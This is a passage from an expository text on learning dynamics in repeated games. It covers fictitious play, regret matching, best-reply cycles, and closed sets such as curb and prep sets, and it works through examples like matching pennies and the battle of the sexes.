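2. (T, T) for 3 units, until the row player's share of heads has fallen to 1/2 and the column player switches to heads.
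3. (T, H) for 1 unit, until the column player's share of heads is back up to 1/4.
4. (H, H) for 1 unit, until the row player's share of heads is back up to 1/2.

The same four phases then repeat. Each lap takes 8 units and divides them exactly in the equilibrium proportions, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The opening unit counts for less and less, so the column player's overall share of heads falls from 1 to 3/9, 5/17 and 7/25 after successive laps, and approaches 1/4. The row player's average payoff approaches 3/4, which is less than she gets in the memoryless chain with fixed switching probabilities, while the column player does equally well in both.

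If fictitious play follows a stable cycle of four profiles, its time average converges to a Nash equilibrium, according to Biggar and Papadimitriou's *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026). This need not happen on longer cycles. According to Berger's *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property* (2004), fictitious play converges in every two-by-two game in which neither player ever gets the same payoff from both actions against the same action of the opponent. Koichi Miyasawa had proved convergence for two-by-two games in 1961 using a particular tie-breaking rule. Dov Monderer and Aner Sela showed in *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property* (1996) that fictitious play can fail to converge without such a rule.

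Convergence here is in players' beliefs about each other, not in their actions. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, object that players in fictitious play almost never mix. They jump from one pure action to another, typically in cycles that lengthen when play proceeds in separate rounds. An opponent who noticed the pattern could exploit it, but the players go on treating each other's choices as random draws from a fixed distribution. Strictly speaking, fictitious play has no recurrent class here either, because its state is the whole record of play, which grows every round and so never repeats.

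Fudenberg and Kreps propose a stronger test, in which the players' intended strategies must converge. They show how this can happen if each player's payoffs vary slightly at random from round to round and only she sees the variation. A player then nearly always has a strict preference, but her choice looks random to her opponent. In two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed, learning close to fictitious play then converges to that equilibrium with probability 1. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) instead modifies fictitious play so that the strategies converge in every game where the averages already do.

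A chain with finitely many states can also produce the equilibrium frequencies, if its rule has the players look for them. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 paper gives such a rule. In the tripled game, eight rounds of memory are enough. If the last four rounds repeat the four before them, and a player's frequencies over those four are a best reply to her opponent's, she continues the pattern. Otherwise she chooses at random. Play eventually settles into a four-round pattern in which the row player shows heads twice and the column player once.

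But the rule fixes only each player's separate frequencies, and the payoffs depend on which actions the players choose in the same round. If the row player repeats H, H, T, T while the column player repeats H, T, T, T, the row player averages 5/4 and the column player 1/4. If the column player repeats T, T, H, T instead, the averages are 1/4 and 3/4. Both patterns have the equilibrium frequencies, but neither gives the equilibrium payoffs of 3/4 and 1/2.

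When a game has many equilibria, the averages may also keep moving among them. Suppose the column player in the original matching pennies has a third action, passing, which gives the row player 1/4 whatever she shows, and let the column player's payoff be the negative of the row player's. In equilibrium the column player passes, and the row player may show heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in games like this, if play begins with no prior beliefs, the row player's average never settles on a single equilibrium, however the players break ties.

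This happens because the row player keeps showing the same side of the coin while the column player passes. If the column player has shown heads more often than tails, the row player goes on showing heads until her share of heads passes 3/4. The column player then stops passing and shows tails, and the row player eventually switches to tails. Her share of heads approaches the range of equilibria but does not settle at any point in it.

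### A weak equilibrium that play hardly ever leaves

A recurrent class shows where play can go, but not how much time it spends there. Saran and Serrano give an example in which this matters a great deal. In their example, $g$ is zero or a small positive number.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 10, 30 | 40, 35 | 60 + $g$, 25 |
| **U** | 0, 20 | 50, 15 | 60, 20 |

If $g = 0$, the profile (U, R) is an equilibrium in which both players face a tie. The row player would also get 60 from D, and the column player 20 from L. Under regret matching, players move only when they expect a strict gain, so they stay. Play can also follow the cycle (U, L) → (D, L) → (D, C) → (U, C) → (U, L), but at (U, C) the column player gains as much from R as from L. She eventually chooses R, and play then stays at (U, R). This weak equilibrium is therefore the only recurrent class.

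If $g$ is positive, however small, the row player gains at (U, R) by switching from U to D. The column player then does better with L or C, and play returns to the cycle. The only recurrent class is now the whole game. In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player mixes equally between U and D and the column player mixes equally between L and C, so (U, R) has probability zero.

Yet play is still almost always at (U, R). Suppose players remember one round and switch to a better action with probability equal to the gain divided by a constant $c$, which is large enough to keep the probabilities below 1. A stay at (U, R) then lasts $c/g$ rounds on average, and a trip through the other five profiles lasts $5c/6$ rounds. The share of time at (U, R) is therefore

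$$\frac{c/g}{c/g + 5c/6} = \frac{6}{6 + 5g},$$

which is 55% for $g = 1$ and 99.2% for $g = 0.01$. Saran and Serrano prove that the same thing happens with any fixed memory length $m$. As $g$ shrinks to zero, the transition probabilities approach those of the game with $g = 0$, where (U, R) is the only place play can end. For each $m$, one can therefore choose $g$ so small that play spends as close to all its time there as one likes.

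They present the example as a contrast to a well-known theorem about regret matching with unlimited memory. The theorem uses correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Imagine a referee who draws a profile at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player her part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Formally, if $\psi(a)$ is the probability of profile $a$, then for every player $i$ and every pair of her actions $j$ and $k$,

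$$\sum_{a:\,a_i = j} \psi(a)\,\bigl[u_i(k, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr] \le 0.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' instructions are independent. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) that if all players use regret matching and remember every round, the frequencies of the profiles converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. This doesn't imply convergence to a single point of that set or to a Nash equilibrium. In Saran and Serrano's game with $g > 0$, however, the set has only one member, the mixed equilibrium, which puts probability 1/4 on each profile of the cycle. Players with unlimited memory therefore converge to those frequencies, while players with a long but finite memory can spend nearly all their time away from them.

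The sum in the definition, which is also a player's average regret for having chosen $j$ rather than $k$, explains the difference. With unlimited memory, every positive regret of this kind must shrink to zero. If play were nearly always at (U, R), the row player's regret for not choosing D would stay close to $g$, so this can't be the long-run outcome. With finite memory, her regret can stay at $g$ forever because it is too small to make her switch often.

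Saran and Serrano describe the result as very far from the correlated equilibrium. This is true of the frequencies, but the result is close in terms of incentives, because no player at (U, R) can gain more than $g$ by switching. The average payoffs are far apart. With a short memory, the row player gets close to 60 and the column player close to 20, while with unlimited memory each gets 25.

Both players would prefer (D, R) to (U, R), since (D, R) pays the row player $60 + g$ and the column player 25. That is more than twice what the row player gets in the mixed equilibrium, and the same as what the column player gets there. But at (D, R) the column player could get 30 from L or 35 from C, so play with a one-round memory stays there for an average of only $c/15$ rounds at a time.

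## The battle of the sexes: players who revise together and never coordinate

In matching pennies, play keeps moving because one player always wants to leave the present cell. Play can also keep moving when both players want to coordinate, if they revise at the same moment. The standard example is the battle of the sexes. A man and a woman would rather spend the evening together than apart, but she prefers the ballet and he prefers the football, so one of them has to yield. Peyton Young's version, which Bokrantz reproduces, has these payoffs ("insist" stands for not yielding):

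| | Yield | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | 1, √2 |
| **Insist** | √2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two profiles in which exactly one player yields are strict equilibria. If a player believes the other will yield with probability $q$, her expected payoff is $1-q$ from yielding and $\sqrt2\,q$ from insisting. She yields if $q$ is below $1/(1+\sqrt2) = \sqrt2-1$, or about 0.414. In the mixed equilibrium, both players yield with this probability, and each has an expected payoff of about 0.586.

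### Best replies to the whole memory

Suppose both players choose simultaneously in every round, and each plays a best reply to the frequencies of the other's actions over the last $m$ rounds. This is adaptive play with the sample size equal to the memory length.

With a memory of one round, each player replies to the other's latest action. If both yield or both insist in one round, both switch in the next, so play alternates forever between these two zero-payoff profiles. Together they form one recurrent class, and each of the two equilibria, being absorbing, forms another.

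With a memory of two rounds, a player yields only if the other insisted in both of them, because a remembered share of one half is already above 0.414. Players who have made the same choices so far then go through this cycle:

| Both players' last two actions | Remembered share of yielding | Both players' next action |
|---|---|---|
| Insist, Insist | 0 | Yield |
| Insist, Yield | 1/2 | Insist |
| Yield, Insist | 1/2 | Insist |

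After the last row, both have insisted twice and the cycle starts again. Of the 16 possible two-round records, six lead into this cycle and five lead to each equilibrium. The six include records in which the players coordinated once. For example, if only the row player yielded in the first round and both yielded in the second, each remembers the other yielding at least half the time, so both insist and enter the cycle.

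The same thing happens with any longer memory. Let $T$ be the largest whole number below $(\sqrt2-1)m$, so that a player yields if the other yielded at most $T$ times in the last $m$ rounds. If both players have the same record, they keep making the same choice. Both yield whenever the count is $T$ or less and insist whenever it is higher, so the count soon moves only between $T$ and $T+1$. They yield at $T$ and insist at $T+1$. Either way, the remembered rounds and the new one together contain exactly $T+1$ yields. The pattern must therefore repeat every $m+1$ rounds, and each player yields in a share

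$$\frac{T+1}{m+1}$$

of them. This is 5/11, or about 0.455, for a memory of ten rounds, and 42/101, or about 0.416, for a memory of 100. It approaches the equilibrium probability as $m$ grows, but both players get zero in every round. A longer memory also adds traps. With ten rounds there are 42 different cycles of this kind.

The irrational payoff rules out ties. A player is indifferent only if the remembered share of yielding is exactly $\sqrt2-1$, which is impossible because a share of $m$ rounds is always rational. If the payoff were 2 instead of $\sqrt2$, players would be indifferent at a share of one third, which can happen with a memory of three rounds. They might then toss coins, and one might yield while the other insisted. With a memory of two rounds, replacing $\sqrt2$ with any payoff above 1 gives the same three-round cycle, even if the two players' payoffs differ.

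Rare mistakes do not necessarily eliminate the cycle either. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions* (Wicks and Greenwald, 2012) calculates long-run play with payoffs of 2 and 1. If both players see a full two-round memory, then as mistakes become rare, play spends a third of its time in the cycle and a third at each equilibrium. A single mistake can move play from an equilibrium into the cycle or out of it again. Young's result that only conventions are stochastically stable therefore requires incomplete sampling. With memories of three or four rounds, however, Wicks and Greenwald found that play spends all its time at the two equilibria, even when players see the whole memory.

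### Equilibrium frequencies without equilibrium play

Fudenberg and Kreps use a similar example to argue that players can match the equilibrium frequencies without playing the equilibrium. Their players follow fictitious play, and the payoffs are again 2 and 1. This time the irrational number is in the players' initial beliefs, and it prevents ties. Each player's frequencies converge to those of the mixed equilibrium, in which each player insists two thirds of the time and yields one third, but the two players always insist at the same time and yield at the same time.

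If the players chose independently with these probabilities, they would coordinate in 4/9 of the rounds and receive an average payoff of 2/3 each. Each player's beliefs also lead her to expect 2/3, but she gets zero in every round.

As in matching pennies, the players' beliefs converge, but Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that anyone would keep ignoring such a striking cycle. They add a third player, whose best action depends on whether the first two make the same choice at least two thirds of the time. If she looks only at how often each player makes each choice and assumes the two choose independently, she puts the chance of a match at 5/9 and chooses the wrong action. If she looks at the record of their choices together, she sees that they match every time. It would be just as odd for the two players to ignore this as it would be for her.

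Fudenberg and Kreps concede that their example is a special case, because for almost all payoffs in two-by-two games, fictitious play produces no lasting correlation between the players' actions. They conjecture that larger games have examples that persist under small changes in the payoffs. With a short memory, the trap persists under such changes even in the two-by-two game, because the shares that players compare with their switching point can take only a few values.

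### The timing of the moves

If one player revises at a time and looks only at the last profile, the trap disappears. Whoever revises next insists if both have yielded and yields if both have insisted, and either way play reaches an equilibrium. Young's example is a potential game, with potential $\sqrt2$ at each equilibrium, $\sqrt2-1$ when both insist and 0 when both yield. The two equilibria are the preference graph's only sink equilibria, and the trap does not appear in the graph.

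When players revise simultaneously, each chooses the action that would be best if the other did not change theirs. The same problem arises in the stag hunt. If one hunter has chosen Stag and the other Hare, and both best-reply at the same time in every round, they swap actions forever. Each averages a payoff of 1.5 per round, less than the 2 each would get if both hunted hares.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, show that this is typical of large two-player potential games. They draw the potential of each profile at random and let both players best-reply at once to the last profile. If there are enough actions, play enters a two-round cycle within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. The players then alternate between profiles $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$, while $(a, b')$ and $(a', b)$ are both equilibria.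 As in Young's game, the players would reach an equilibrium if only one of them moved, since $a'$ is the best reply to $b$ and $b$ is the best reply to $a'$. In simulations with three or more players, however, the probability of reaching an equilibrium rose towards one as the number of actions grew.

Even when players move one at a time, the order can affect whether they reach equilibrium. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) found in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that the order makes essentially no difference to convergence in potential games. Across all large games, however, best replies almost never reach a pure equilibrium if players take turns in a fixed order. If the order is random, they almost always reach one when one exists.

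Players who move simultaneously can still escape if something, such as inertia, makes them act differently. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, describe a rule in which each player independently best-replies with some probability $p$ and otherwise repeats her last action. In Young's game with a one-round memory, play leaves the trap as soon as exactly one player best-replies, which has probability $2p(1-p)$ each round. The wait averages two rounds if $p$ is 1/2 and about 50 if $p$ is 0.99. Young proved in 2004 that best replies with inertia reach a pure equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game.

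Players can also escape the trap if they sample only part of their memory. Suppose they remember two rounds, one in which both yielded and one in which both insisted, and each samples one round at random. With probability 1/2 they draw different rounds, so one insists and the other yields. They repeat those choices in the next round with probability 1/2, and their memory then contains only that equilibrium. They therefore have a 1/4 chance of escaping permanently within two rounds.

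Players can also randomise deliberately. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, 2014) analyses a rule under which a player keeps her action if it is a best reply to the last round and otherwise picks any of her actions at random. In Young's game, players following this rule reach an equilibrium in two rounds on average. They also reach one in every two-player game that has a pure equilibrium, provided that one player has only two actions.

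No deterministic rule with one round of memory can lead players who know only their own payoffs to a pure equilibrium in every game of a given size. Jaggard and colleagues found a deterministic rule that succeeds with three rounds. Such a rule has to give the two players different instructions, because in a symmetric game two players with the same instructions and the same record always do the same thing.

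### Pairs who learn to alternate

People in laboratories often take turns yielding, which none of these rules produces. Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, had 20 pairs at the California Institute of Technology play a battle of the sexes for 40 rounds, with the same partner throughout. When one player yielded and the other insisted, the one who yielded earned 9 and the other earned 15. If both yielded or both insisted, they earned nothing. Players could also choose numbers between the two actions, which paid what the corresponding mixed strategies would pay on average. They knew both players' payoffs and saw the other's choice after each round.

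Arifovic and Ledyard classified the pairs by their play in the last four rounds. Eight pairs alternated between the two equilibria, six had settled on one of them, and six did neither. On average, the alternating pairs began alternating in round 8, and the settled pairs settled between rounds 5 and 6. This method may undercount the alternating pairs, because a pair that switched equilibria every five rounds, for example, could look settled in the last four.

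In further sessions, Arifovic and Ledyard told some players only their own payoffs. They also tried asymmetric payoffs, where the two players earned 20 and 10 in one equilibrium, 9 and 17 in the other, and 3 each if they failed to coordinate. Each row of the table covers 20 or 21 pairs.

| Payoffs known | Game | Alternated | Settled on one equilibrium | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' | Symmetric | 40% | 30% | 30% |
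| Both players' | Asymmetric | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Own only | Symmetric | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Own only | Asymmetric | 5% | 65% | 30% |

The clearest difference is in the asymmetric game, where eight pairs alternated when they knew both players' payoffs and only one pair did without that information. In the symmetric game the difference is eight pairs against six, which could easily be chance.

Hanaki (2005) notes in *Individual and Social Learning* that standard models such as fictitious play have difficulty reproducing alternation, although people find it easily. In Young's game, alternation breaks down because players respond to how often the other yielded and ignore the order, so they cannot tell whose turn it is. Suppose two players with a two-round memory have just taken turns, the row player yielding first and the column player second. Each remembers the other yielding half the time,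 so both insist. In the next round, the row player still remembers the column player yielding once and insists again, while the column player remembers only insistence and yields. From then on the column player always yields.

### A cycle that is an equilibrium of the repeated game

When the same two people play many rounds, they are playing a larger game, called a repeated game. A strategy in it is a plan for every round, which may depend on all earlier rounds, and players care about their total payoff. Alternation is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Suppose both players plan to take turns yielding, no matter what happens. In each round they plan to play one of the two equilibria of the single round, so a player who deviates gets 0 instead of 1 or $\sqrt2$. She gains nothing later, because the other player follows the same plan regardless. The equilibrium therefore needs no threat of punishment,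 and the same argument works for any sequence of single-round equilibria.

In Young's game, alternation gives each player an average payoff of about 1.21 per round, more than twice that of the mixed equilibrium. The cycle in which both yield and then both insist is not an equilibrium of the repeated game, since either player would gain by doing the opposite. But each player yields exactly half the time in both this cycle and alternation.

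A player who looked ahead could also exploit an opponent who only best-replies to the past. If she kept insisting on her preferred outcome, the opponent would soon remember nothing else and would then yield in every round. Young's model avoids this problem by drawing new players from large groups each round, so nobody has a regular opponent to exploit or take turns with.

Players who both want to alternate can still fail to coordinate, because one of them has to yield first. In a typical pair in Arifovic and Ledyard's experiment, one player alternated from the start and the other soon joined in. Arifovic and Ledyard also simulated pairs of learners who try out plans of one or two rounds and keep those that would have earned high payoffs. The share of pairs that ended up alternating was 5% when neither learner began with the idea, 91% when one did and 61% when both did. In the last case, both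 learners insisted first and then both yielded, so they started in the same zero-payoff cycle as Young's players with a one-round memory. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Coordination and Conflict Problems* (2008) studies a strategy that avoids this by having players randomise independently before they take turns.

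## A game with a strict equilibrium and a separate trapped cycle

In the battle of the sexes, players escape the trap once they stop revising at the same moment. Other traps survive any change in timing, even in games that have a strict equilibrium. Saran and Serrano give this example:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **U** | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
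| **Û** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The profile (Û, R) is a strict equilibrium, since each player gets 1 there and would get 0 from any other action. It is the only pure equilibrium. The six cells in rows U, M and D and columns L and C come from the three-by-two game in the first section, with its column R renamed C. The only changed payoff is the column player's at (U, C), which is −1 instead of 0.

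### Tracing the better replies

If players look only at the last round and switch only to actions that would have given them a strictly higher payoff, there is a set of five profiles that play cannot leave once it enters.

| Profile | Who can gain | Next profile |
|---|---|---|
| (D, L) | Column player, by choosing C (1 instead of 0) | (D, C) |
| (D, C) | Row player, by choosing M (2 instead of 0) | (M, C) |
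| (M, C) | Column player, by choosing L (1 instead of 0) | (M, L) |
| (M, L) | Row player, by choosing U or D (1 or 2 instead of 0) | (U, L) or (D, L) |
| (U, L) | Row player, by choosing D (2 instead of 1) | (D, L) |

Only one player can gain by deviating at each of these profiles, so it makes no difference whether the players revise in turn or at the same time. Inertia doesn't let them escape the cycle, because it only delays the next move.

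Play can reach the equilibrium from each of the other six profiles. It always does so from (U, R), where the only better reply is Û. At (Û, L), (Û, C), (M, R) and (D, R), one player can gain by moving to the equilibrium and the other by moving into the trap. At (U, C), the row player can gain by switching to M and the column player by switching to L or R, but only the switch to R leads to the equilibrium. Suppose a fair coin picks who revises, players choose equally among their better replies, and all twelve starting profiles are equally likely. Play then ends at the equilibrium with probability 17/48, or about 35%, and otherwise in the trap.

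As in the three-by-two game, players who choose only best replies skip (U, L) and cycle through the other four profiles, with average payoffs of 1 for the row player and 1/2 for the column player. Unlike in that game, these averages are inefficient, because (Û, R) gives both players 1.

The column player could end the cycle if she looked ahead. At (D, L) she gets 0, and she would also get 0 from R. If she played R until the row player revised, the row player would switch to Û, and both would get 1 in every later round. But a player who considers only the next payoff chooses C, which gives her 1 immediately. The row player has less reason to end the cycle, since she averages 1 either way.

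The trap also depends on what players do at ties. At (M, L), the row player gets 0 from either M or Û. If she sometimes switches between tied actions, play can move to (Û, L), where the column player gains by switching to R. Abbadi and colleagues use a graph that includes arrows for ties, so the strict equilibrium is its only sink equilibrium.

### Better replies to separate samples

Play can also escape if the players sample different past rounds. Saran and Serrano study a version of regret matching in which each player separately draws $s$ of the last $m$ rounds at random. She then either repeats the latest action she took in her sample or switches to one that would have raised her average payoff in the sample.

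Suppose players remember two rounds and sample one. If the last two profiles were (M, C) and then (M, L), the next rounds may go like this:

1. The row player draws (M, L) and switches from M to U. The column player draws (M, C) and repeats C. They play (U, C).
2. Both draw (U, C). The row player repeats U, and the column player switches to R, which would have given her 0 instead of −1. They play (U, R).
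3. Both draw (U, R). The row player switches to Û, and the column player repeats R. They play (Û, R).
4. Both draw (Û, R) and repeat it. The equilibrium now fills the memory, and play never leaves it.

The key step is (U, C), which players in the trap never reach if they both react to the same last round. The row player has a reason to choose U after seeing L, while the column player may still be playing C in response to an earlier round. These choices coincide only because the players have sampled different rounds. From any record of past play, they can either reach the equilibrium directly or get to (M, C) and then (M, L), so the equilibrium is the only recurrent class. Compared with the four-profile cycle, the new rule doubles the column player's long-run payoff without lowering the row player's.

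### Sets closed under same-or-better replies

Saran and Serrano describe these traps with two kinds of closed set. A set of profiles is closed under same-or-better replies if play stays in it whenever each player either repeats her action or switches to a strictly better reply to the current profile, even if several players switch at once. If players remember one round, the recurrent classes are exactly the minimal closed sets, meaning those that contain no smaller closed set. This game has two minimal closed sets, the equilibrium and the five-profile trap.

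The other kind must also be a product set, so it contains every combination of the actions in it. The trap is not a product set, because U and C both appear in it but the profile (U, C) does not. Adding (U, C) brings in R, which is a better reply to U than C is, and R in turn brings in Û. The equilibrium is therefore the only minimal closed product set.

Saran and Serrano prove that when the samples are small enough compared with the memory, the profiles that appear in a recurrent class form a minimal closed product set, and every minimal closed product set arises in this way.

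1. Players never leave a closed product set once it accounts for everything they remember. If a player switches because another action would have raised her average payoff, that action must have been better in at least one round of her sample. It therefore belongs to the set, and since this is a product set, so does any combination of the players' new actions.
2. Every recurrent class contains a whole closed product set. Take any profile in the class. By sampling it repeatedly, the players can fill their memory with it. They can then play every combination of same-or-better replies to that profile for $s$ rounds each, then every combination of replies to the new profiles, and so on, until no new actions appear.
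3. A minimal closed product set contains the profiles of some recurrent class, by part 1. Those profiles include a closed product set, by part 2. Since the original set contains no smaller one, all three must be the same.

The proof requires a memory longer than $s$ times the number of profiles, so that players can still sample early profiles while adding new ones. For this game with samples of one round, the memory would have to be at least 13 rounds, but two rounds were enough.

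When players use their whole memory instead of sampling, Saran and Serrano have a complete answer only for weakly acyclic games. For other games, they prove that each minimal closed product set contains the profiles of at least one recurrent class. They also show that the profiles of a recurrent class must form a closed set that does not contain a smaller closed product set.

The five-profile trap meets this condition, but that alone doesn't guarantee that players with a longer memory stay in it. Players who remember two or three rounds do stay, because play can leave only through (U, C), and no record that arises in the trap leads the row player to choose U and the column player to choose C in the same round. The theorem doesn't determine whether players who remember more than three rounds stay.

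### Best replies and curb sets

Separate samples do not free players who choose only best replies. Suppose the column player expects M with probability $p$ and D with probability $1-p$. She then expects $p$ from L, $1-p$ from C and 0 from R, so her best reply is always L or C. If the row player expects L with probability $q$ and C with probability $1-q$, her expected payoffs are

$$\text{Û}: 0, \qquad \text{U}: q, \qquad \text{M}: 2(1-q), \qquad \text{D}: 2q.$$

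Her best reply is always M or D. Players who remember only M, D, L and C therefore never choose anything else, however they sample the record.

The escape described earlier relied on U, which pays more than M against L but is not a best reply to any belief. A row player who chooses D with probability 0.6 and M and Û with probability 0.2 each expects 1.2 against L, 0.4 against C and 0.2 against R, which is more than U pays in each case.

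The block $\{M, D\} \times \{L, C\}$ is a curb ("closed under rational behaviour") set, a concept Basu and Weibull introduced in 1991. A curb set is a product set of actions that contains every best reply to every belief about play within it. This one is minimal because following best replies from any of its profiles leads around the four-profile cycle, which uses all four actions. The only other minimal curb set is the strict equilibrium.

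Hurkens proves that in every finite game, if the memory is long enough, each recurrent class lies within one minimal curb set, and each minimal curb set contains exactly one recurrent class. His players may hold any belief about the others that gives positive probability only to actions in the memory, and they choose every best reply to such a belief with positive probability. These beliefs vary so much that players eventually choose actions from a minimal curb set for long enough to fill the memory. From then on, all their best replies are in that set, so they never choose an action outside it.

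Young proved a related result for adaptive play in his 1998 book *Individual Strategy and Social Structure*. According to Saran and Serrano, he showed that play converges to a minimal curb set in generic games, which have no special coincidences among the payoffs.

Players who accept any better reply may therefore leave the trap, while players who accept only the best reply stay in it. Players who accept any better reply but react only to the last round also stay, so choosiness alone does not explain the difference.

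### The equilibrium inside a curb set

Every curb set contains all the actions used in some Nash equilibrium. If the players can use only actions in the set, the smaller game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. In that equilibrium everyone uses only actions from the set, and a curb set contains every best reply to such play. No player can therefore gain by switching to an action outside the set, so the equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the full game.

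In Saran and Serrano's game, this argument gives a mixed equilibrium in which the row player chooses M and D with probability 1/2 each, and the column player chooses L and C with probability 1/2 each. The expected payoffs are 1 and 1/2, the same as the players' average payoffs in the four-profile cycle, so this equilibrium is also worse than (Û, R).

Play need not settle at this equilibrium, because the theorems establish only which actions survive. Under Hurkens's rule, a row player who remembers both L and C may choose either M or D, since each is a best reply to some belief about those two actions. The probabilities of M and D depend on how she forms her beliefs, and the rule does not require them to be 1/2. Hurkens notes that play may keep moving within the set.

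Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, add more structure to find out what happens inside. They object that in models with a finite memory, play near a mixed equilibrium depends too heavily on the order of the remembered rounds. Their players can sample any past round, but are less likely to draw older ones. The round $\tau$ periods ago has probability $(1-\beta)\beta^{\tau-1}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $p(t)$ lists the probabilities of drawing each of a player's past actions, then

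$$p(t+1) = \beta\,p(t) + (1-\beta)\,e(t),$$

where $e(t)$ puts probability 1 on the action she has just taken. These probabilities contain all the information the rule needs, so the order of past rounds no longer matters separately. In generic two-player games whose minimal curb sets have at most two actions per player, as here, play eventually concentrates around Nash equilibria, or around points close to them if the samples are small.

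### Closed sets for other rules

Game theorists have defined further sets to match other revision rules. The table compares where else play can remain in Saran and Serrano's game under each of the five rules, besides the strict equilibrium, which is stable under all of them.

| How players revise | Matching set | Other trap in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Any better reply to the last round | Minimal set closed under same-or-better replies | The five profiles |
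| Any better reply to a small separate sample | Minimal closed product set | None |
| Any best reply to a belief about recent play | Minimal curb set | {M, D} × {L, C} |
| The most recently used best reply to such a belief | Minimal prep set | {M, D} × {L, C} |
| A small share of a large population at a time switches to best replies | Cyclically stable set | The mixed equilibrium |

A prep set must contain at least one best reply to every belief about play within it, whereas a curb set must contain all of them. In *Learning to be Prepared*, Kets and Voorneveld (2005) prove that play settles in a minimal prep set if each player chooses a best reply to a belief based on the last $T$ rounds and breaks ties in favour of the action she used most recently. The theorem assumes that players have tried all their actions at least once and that $T$ is large enough. Eight rounds are enough for this game,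 while the bound that Kets and Voorneveld attribute to Hurkens gives ten.

The difference matters when best replies tie. In the two-by-two game at the start of the section on matching pennies, the weak equilibrium (U, L) is a minimal prep set but not a curb set, because D is also a best reply to L. Players who stick to their most recent best reply can stay at (U, L), but players who might choose any best reply eventually leave.

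Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, look instead at large populations whose members meet at random. At any moment only a small share of people change their action, so the state of the population, $x(t)$, moves continuously:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha\,\bigl(h(t) - x(t)\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha \ge 0$ is the speed of adjustment, and $h(t)$ is a best reply to some state within $\varepsilon$ of $x(t)$, because people observe the population imperfectly. A state $z$ is accessible from a state $y$ if such paths starting at $y$ can get arbitrarily close to $z$ with arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. A cyclically stable set is a set of mixed-strategy profiles that are all accessible from one another and from which no outside profile is accessible. It is a mixed-strategy counterpart of a recurrent class.

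Gilboa and Matsui prove that every game has at least one cyclically stable set. If such a set has only one member, it is a Nash equilibrium. Every strict equilibrium forms such a set by itself, and they note that the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies does too. So does the mixed equilibrium in the block $\{M, D\} \times \{L, C\}$, which has the same pattern of best replies. Under gradual adjustment, the population therefore has an equilibrium in place of the individual players' trapped cycle.

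Gilboa and Matsui construct an example with one population and three actions. Its only Nash equilibrium uses each action a third of the time, but this equilibrium does not belong to any cyclically stable set. Instead, the population travels around a triangle whose corners are the shares (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), (0.16, 0.20, 0.64) and (0.04, 0.80, 0.16). Small errors can move the population from the equilibrium to the triangle, and it never returns. Gilboa and Matsui regard this as a criticism of using Nash equilibrium to study large populations, not as a flaw in their own concept, the cyclically stable set.

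Demuynck, Herings and colleagues (2017) define the myopic stable set in *The Myopic Stable Set for Social Environments*. In a finite game, it is the union of all closed cycles under better replies, counting each pure equilibrium as a cycle of one profile. The set is unique, and in Saran and Serrano's game it contains the five profiles of the trap and (Û, R). The disadvantage of this single prediction is that it does not distinguish the efficient outcome from the inefficient one.

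### Young's twelve-step cycle

Young had already shown that players may not find a strict equilibrium even when one exists. Bokrantz reports that *The Evolution of Conventions* includes a two-player game with a strict equilibrium and a twelve-step best-reply cycle that avoids it. If the equilibrium is also missing from the players' initial record, adaptive play may never reach it. This is why Young's convergence theorem requires weak acyclicity. Unless some best replies tie, players alternate moves along such a cycle, so a twelve-step cycle uses six actions of each player.

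Players who remember several rounds can sometimes escape a cycle of best replies to single actions. Suppose the row player's payoff from Û in Saran and Serrano's game were 1.5 instead of 0 against both L and C. D would still be her best reply to L, and M her best reply to C, so players who best-reply to the last round could still follow the four-profile cycle. But a row player who had seen L and C equally often would expect 1 from M or D and 1.5 from Û. She would choose Û, the column player could respond with R, and play could settle at (Û, R), which would be the only minimal curb set.

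The curb condition goes beyond a list of best replies by covering every mixture of the actions in the set. If even one mixture has a best reply outside the set, play may leave the set and reach the equilibrium.

### How common are best-reply cycles?

To see whether such games are unusual, researchers draw the payoffs at random and count the cycles. In the simplest model, two players have $n$ actions each, and every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, so each action has exactly one best reply and every pure equilibrium is strict.

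Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, calculated how often cycles and pure equilibria occur together. With 30 actions per player, the shares are as follows:

| Structure of the game | Share of games |
|---|---|
| At least one pure equilibrium and at least one best-reply cycle | 48% |
| Best-reply cycles but no pure equilibrium | 36% |
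| Pure equilibria but no best-reply cycle | 16% |

Almost half of these games therefore resemble Saran and Serrano's, with a strict equilibrium and a separate cycle. In total, 84% have a cycle.

The calculation starts by counting the possible cycles. For a cycle in which each player uses $\ell$ actions, one can choose and arrange the actions in

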